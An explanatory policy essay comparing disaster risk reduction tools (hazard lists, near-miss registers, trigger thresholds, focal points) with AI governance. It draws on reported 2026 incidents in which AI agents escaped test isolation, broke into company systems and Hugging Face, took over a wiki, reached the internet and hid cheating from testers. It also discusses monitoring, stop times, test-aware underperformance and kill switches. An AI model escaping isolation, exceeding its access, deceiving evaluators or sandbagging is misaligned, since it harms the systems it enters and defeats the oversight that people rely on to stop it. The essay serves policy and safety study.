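Documents about AI risk go out of date because AI changes quickly. OpenAI is rewriting its main safety policy, much of which dates from 2023, when the risks were still theoretical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. UNDRR's list of hazards, by comparison, will probably not change again until around 2030.

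Disaster planners have least experience with hazards that adapt. Unlike asteroids, which don't react to telescopes, AI systems already react to tests. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. An AI system may therefore behave differently after passing a test, whereas a flood wall will behave the same way in a flood of the size it was tested for.

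OpenAI wants to borrow the "safety case" from nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls it a goal to work toward, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability. Making a safety case is easier for a nuclear reactor, because engineers know what the reactor is supposed to do and how its parts fail.

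The fit also depends on the type of AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides risks into those that follow a straight path from cause to harm and those that arise through feedback between many parts. Chin thinks traditional risk management works for the first group, which includes biological weapons made with AI's help. For the second, Chin recommends methods that examine a whole system and its controls instead of looking for one faulty component.

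### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models under test had entered outside computer systems without permission. The best-documented case happened at OpenAI in early July. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into part of the company's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

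OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests, according to Stanciuc. In September, OpenAI said its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

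The main dates for OpenAI's incidents show how the information spread:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki and fill it with messages | OpenAI, whose leaders knew for weeks before saying so publicly |
| 5 July | OpenAI starts to treat the July break-in as a security incident | OpenAI |
| By 25 July | News outlets cover the break-in | The public |
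| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report on the break-in | The public |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has a report on the wiki | EU regulators, since an unknown date |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents | The public |
| 20 September | An agent in training reaches the internet | OpenAI, within 15 minutes |
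| 23 September | The Security Council discusses loss of control | The Council's 15 members |
| 25 September | OpenAI publishes its report on the 20 September incident | The public |

The dates of OpenAI's investigation come from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which also mentions that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July break-in. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) covers the six later disclosures.

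The wiki case is the clearest example of a company reporting an incident to a regulator. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running, so the event did not clearly meet the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but neither the company nor the Commission has said when. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

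No UN body had a duty to act on any of this. Governments use UNDRR's monitor to report deaths, damage and disrupted services, and the break-ins caused little that they could report there. The UN's AI panel could have published a brief but did not have to. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July, one day after OpenAI began its response. The next is in May 2027.

The Security Council came closest to acting. France, which held the presidency in September, called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting took place 80 days after OpenAI began responding to the July break-in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the Council three days after the agent reached the internet and two days before the company published its account. The Council can discuss any threat to peace, but no rule required it to meet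 about AI. By contrast, a government that found a dangerous new virus would have had to tell the WHO within 24 hours.

### Thirty-five seconds and eighty days

Companies can stop a model much faster than any government could. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system operates at the infrastructure level, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

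If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too. The flood gauges in Nepal had no such safeguard in August 2026, when the flood destroyed them and the loss of their signal triggered no alarm.

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. On 20 September, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

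A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert about it was false. An agent reaching the internet from an isolated environment would seem to warrant such an alert, though OpenAI may have classified this one differently. If the rule applied, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

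The July break-in gives a rough idea of what such delays cost. The agents' 17,600 actions over five days come to about 3,500 a day, or 147 an hour. At that rate, they could have done the following before anyone intervened:

| Delay | Actions |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds (Control Room, after an order) | 1 or 2 |
| 30 minutes (OpenAI's deadline for an unresolved alert) | 73 |
| 2.5 hours (the September incident, after the alert) | 367 |
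| 24 hours (a government's deadline for telling the WHO about an outbreak) | 3,520 |
| 15 days (California's usual deadline for reporting an AI incident) | 52,800 |
| 80 days (from OpenAI's response to the Security Council's meeting) | 281,600 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a reporting deadline isn't meant to stop anything and real agents don't work at a constant rate. But it suggests which jobs an international body could do. No committee could take part in a decision that has to be made within minutes. Before an incident, though, governments could agree on when a company must halt a model and check that the halt works. Afterwards, they could warn other countries that the same thing might happen to them.

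OpenAI made all the larger decisions alone as well. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it put its largest planned training run on hold. After the September incident it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and added two independent layers of protection. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

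OpenAI's pauses were serious steps that cost it money and delayed its work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. But OpenAI chose what to pause, for how long and on what evidence to start again, and its competitors did not have to pause.

### Eight tools and how they transfer

The incidents make it possible to judge the disaster risk tools against real events:

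| Tool | Record so far | AI version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common hazard definitions | Gave officials shared terms, but left AI off the list | An agreed list of dangerous abilities and types of incident | Transfers if changed |
| Loss and near-miss databases | Loss data missed rare events, while near-miss reviews helped nuclear regulators | A shared register of AI near misses | Loss data fail, near-miss data transfer if changed |
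| Early warning chain | Works for distant coasts, often fails near the source | Company monitoring with a link to the people at risk | Transfers if changed |
| Agreed trigger threshold | Worked for asteroid 2024 YR4 | Test results or incidents that oblige a company to pause | Transfers if changed |
| National focal points | Spread from 63 governments to 192 in five years | An official in each government who is always on call | Transfers |
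| Self-reported progress scores | Counted laws and plans, not lower risk | Companies and governments grading their own AI safety | Fails |
| Emergency coordination | Usually began after the damage | Governments and companies meeting before any harm | Transfers if changed |
| Recovery planning | Helps after ordinary disasters, untested on a global one | Plans to run essential services if computers fail | Transfers for limited accidents, fails for irreversible ones |

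### Definitions and near misses

A useful AI hazard list would have to separate a model's abilities from the events and harms that could follow. Chin treats a dangerous ability (such as knowledge of biological weapons) as the hazard, the release of a pathogen as the event, and mass deaths as the consequence. This is practical because companies can test for an ability before anyone is hurt.

The list would also need entries for behaviour, such as escaping from isolation or deceiving a tester, because two models with the same hacking skills may differ greatly in how readily they break rules.

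People would also have to agree on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The UNDRR study's threshold is about 800 million deaths, and Chin's is several million. OpenAI's governance framework, written to match California's law and the EU code, covers events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The highest of these death thresholds is 16 million times the lowest. Governments could use low thresholds to decide which incidents companies must report and high ones to plan for the worst, as long as they gave the two kinds different names. They would also need to revise the list about once a year.

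There are no losses from AI catastrophes to record in a database, but there could already be a dozen or more near misses. OpenAI now asks its staff to report incidents internally, and any employee can propose one for publication. If people disagree about whether to publish, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. The EU arrangement is better but incomplete. Hennis found that its code of practice mentions near misses three times, as something companies should consider when they review their own risks. Hennis also found that the AI Act does not mention them.

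Governments would therefore need to make companies report incidents even when nobody is hurt, and to share the reports with each other. Some American states are moving in this direction. CPO Magazine reports that an Illinois bill gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety failures. Punishing every report would be a mistake, because companies would then classify fewer events as incidents. The EU code sensibly states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which may be one reason OpenAI filed a report that it might not have been required to file.

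The US nuclear regulator calculates how close a reactor near miss came to catastrophe. Analysts could not do this for an AI near miss, but they could make a cruder estimate by counting the safeguards that held. On 20 September the isolation and the automatic stop failed, while the monitoring and the manual stop worked. If later incidents got past more safeguards, governments would have evidence of growing danger even if no one had died.

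### Warnings and triggers

For AI, the monitoring part of the early warning chain has improved quickly. OpenAI's detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.

The communication part barely exists. No international rule requires a company to warn the hospital or bank that its model might attack.

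Unlike tsunami warnings, AI warnings could also do harm, because publishing the details of a break-in could help other people repeat it. Governments could send the details first to the organisations at risk and to cybersecurity teams, and tell the public later. Security researchers already handle software flaws this way.

The monitoring could also get worse. It depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and a model that writes down its intention to break a rule is easier to catch than one that does not. OpenAI therefore tests how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. A warning system for AI would have to treat a drop in that measure as a warning in itself.

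A trigger threshold is probably the most valuable tool that AI governance could borrow, and OpenAI already has one. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of ability and requires safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but the promise is voluntary.

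The threshold had its first serious test on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have Critical hacking abilities. The company kept some of Astra's training running in environments that met its strictest security rules and paused much of the rest. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on preliminary evidence, which TEPCO's managers did not do at Fukushima. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it and decided what counted as a halt. Some outside experts had suggested in July that the models in the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed the company's red lines.

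The asteroid threshold is more reliable because three orbit centres calculate the odds separately and none of them profits from the answer. An AI version would need equally independent outside testers with access to unreleased models and the authority to publish their results. It would also need a fixed list of what a company must do when a model crosses the threshold.

Tests alone would not be enough, because a model that detects a test might deliberately underperform. A model's escape from isolation should therefore trigger a pause regardless of its test scores.

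The asteroid thresholds were still suitable eight years after astronomers published them, but AI thresholds would need frequent revision. Governments would have to delegate the revisions to a technical body, because a committee of 193 states could not agree on new numbers every year.

### Contacts and emergency powers

National focal points are the easiest tool to transfer. Under the International Health Regulations, every state has an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. An AI equivalent could be part of a country's cybersecurity agency, and would need a few officials with technical training and a secure way to receive confidential information. Governments without an AI industry would gain the most, because they now depend on news reports. These offices would be useful only with the reporting duties described above, since otherwise nobody would have to contact them.

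Emergency coordination needs to start before people are hurt and to rely on more than invitations. Guterres's proposed emergency platform would have waited for a severe disruption, and the July break-in did not come close to one. He called for coordinated international action on AI risks on 16 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026), but he can only invite governments and companies to meet, as he did over food and energy in 2022.

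The second change is that somebody in government must be able to order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the U.S. House introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling officials to pursue a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

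Experts doubt that an off switch would be enough. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and that the company may not control all of them. This objection applies mostly to released models, because a model in training usually runs on computers that the company controls. Control Room covers models in training. No switch can recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere or whose weights have been stolen, so officials would have to order a halt before either happens.

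### Scores and recovery plans

Self-reported scores would fail for the same reason as the Hyogo Monitor, but with worse consequences. On 19 September, OpenAI could honestly have recorded that its training runs had an automatic stop, but the stop didn't work the next day. Only a realistic test or an incident could have revealed the problem. A company under pressure to release a model also has a stronger reason than a disaster agency to give itself a good score.

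The remedy is to stop relying on self-assessment, since a better questionnaire would not help. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July break-in independently, and the Illinois bill would require a yearly outside audit. OpenAI also lets outside groups test its most capable models before release. These are improvements, but in most places a company can still choose its examiner and what the examiner sees.

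Recovery planning would work for AI accidents that leave the rest of society functioning. Hospitals need paper records and staff who can use them, and power companies need a way to restart a grid without their usual software. The plans would be almost the same whether the cause was an AI agent, a criminal or a bad update.

Recovery planning could also help with gradual loss of control, which Chin distinguishes from sudden loss of control. If people hand over decisions step by step, there is time to keep the skills and equipment they would need to take those decisions back. A government would have to pay people to practise work that machines normally do, but disaster planners already keep generators and food reserves that they hope never to use.

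"Build back better" would fail if AI systems took control and people could not take it back, because it assumes that people are still in charge of rebuilding. Governments could only plan to prevent such a loss of control, so they would have to spend the money that normally goes to recovery on prevention.

### Resilience or binding limits?

People who work on AI risk disagree about how much governments can achieve by making society more resilient. Those who favour resilience note that it reduces losses whatever the cause. Suppose a country spends $1 billion a year on backups and software repairs for its hospitals, and this prevents $1.5 billion in losses from ordinary criminals. The spending is worthwhile even if no AI system ever attacks a hospital, so ministers can approve it without agreeing on how likely such an attack is. They also don't need permission from the United States or China.

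OpenAI makes part of this case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026. The company believes there is a brief "defender's window" in which AI helps people find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them widely. It asks governments to give defenders advanced AI and to address old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance and recovery.

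OpenAI has an interest in this argument, because the public would pay for much of the protection against a danger that OpenAI's products increase. But OpenAI also asks governments to set common rules on transparency, test models before release and work with other countries on slowing development when safety falls behind.

Critics of relying on resilience argue that it does not address the source of the risk. An adaptive AI system can look for a weakness that nobody has fixed, and resilience helps little if the first serious failure is permanent. These critics want binding limits on what companies may build, and inspectors to verify that they comply. Bengio took this position at the Security Council. He said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions", and he called for a licensing system. He rejected the companies' argument that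 competition gives them no choice.

The events of 2026 support the critics on one important point, which is that every halt depended on a company's decision. In the September case, the company's own safeguard also failed. Disaster frameworks have never had a way to deal with this, because natural hazards such as earthquakes have no owner. Neither the Hyogo nor the Sendai text lets anyone inspect the creator of a hazard or order them to stop.

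Some company leaders agree in principle. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that they urged the Council to set international safety standards.

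A company gives up little by asking the Security Council for standards, because the United States opposes binding rules and can veto them. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

The case against binding limits is mostly practical. Negotiators can take years over a treaty, while AI changes within months, so a limit that suited the models of 2026 might be useless or harmful by the time it took effect. Verification is also harder than for nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone can copy a model onto a hard drive. Limits on training would be easier to check than limits on use, because companies train the largest models in enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

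The likely severity of the first serious failure matters more than any of these points. If AI accidents remain alarming but limited, as they were in 2026, people can learn from each one, and resilience and near-miss reports will do a lot of good. If a single failure could be irreversible, there may be no chance to learn from it, and only prevention helps. Nobody has the evidence to rule out an irreversible failure. Governments that cannot agree on limits still have good reason to start on resilience, but it would be a mistake to treat resilience as a substitute for limits.

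One modest form of verification would be for an inspector to arrive without notice, order a company to halt a training run and time how long it took. This would not require a treaty or access to company secrets such as the model's weights or code. An inspector could check OpenAI's 35-second claim this way, and California's order already directs officials to test a switch regularly. A company whose automatic stop didn't work would find out during an inspection rather than during an escape.
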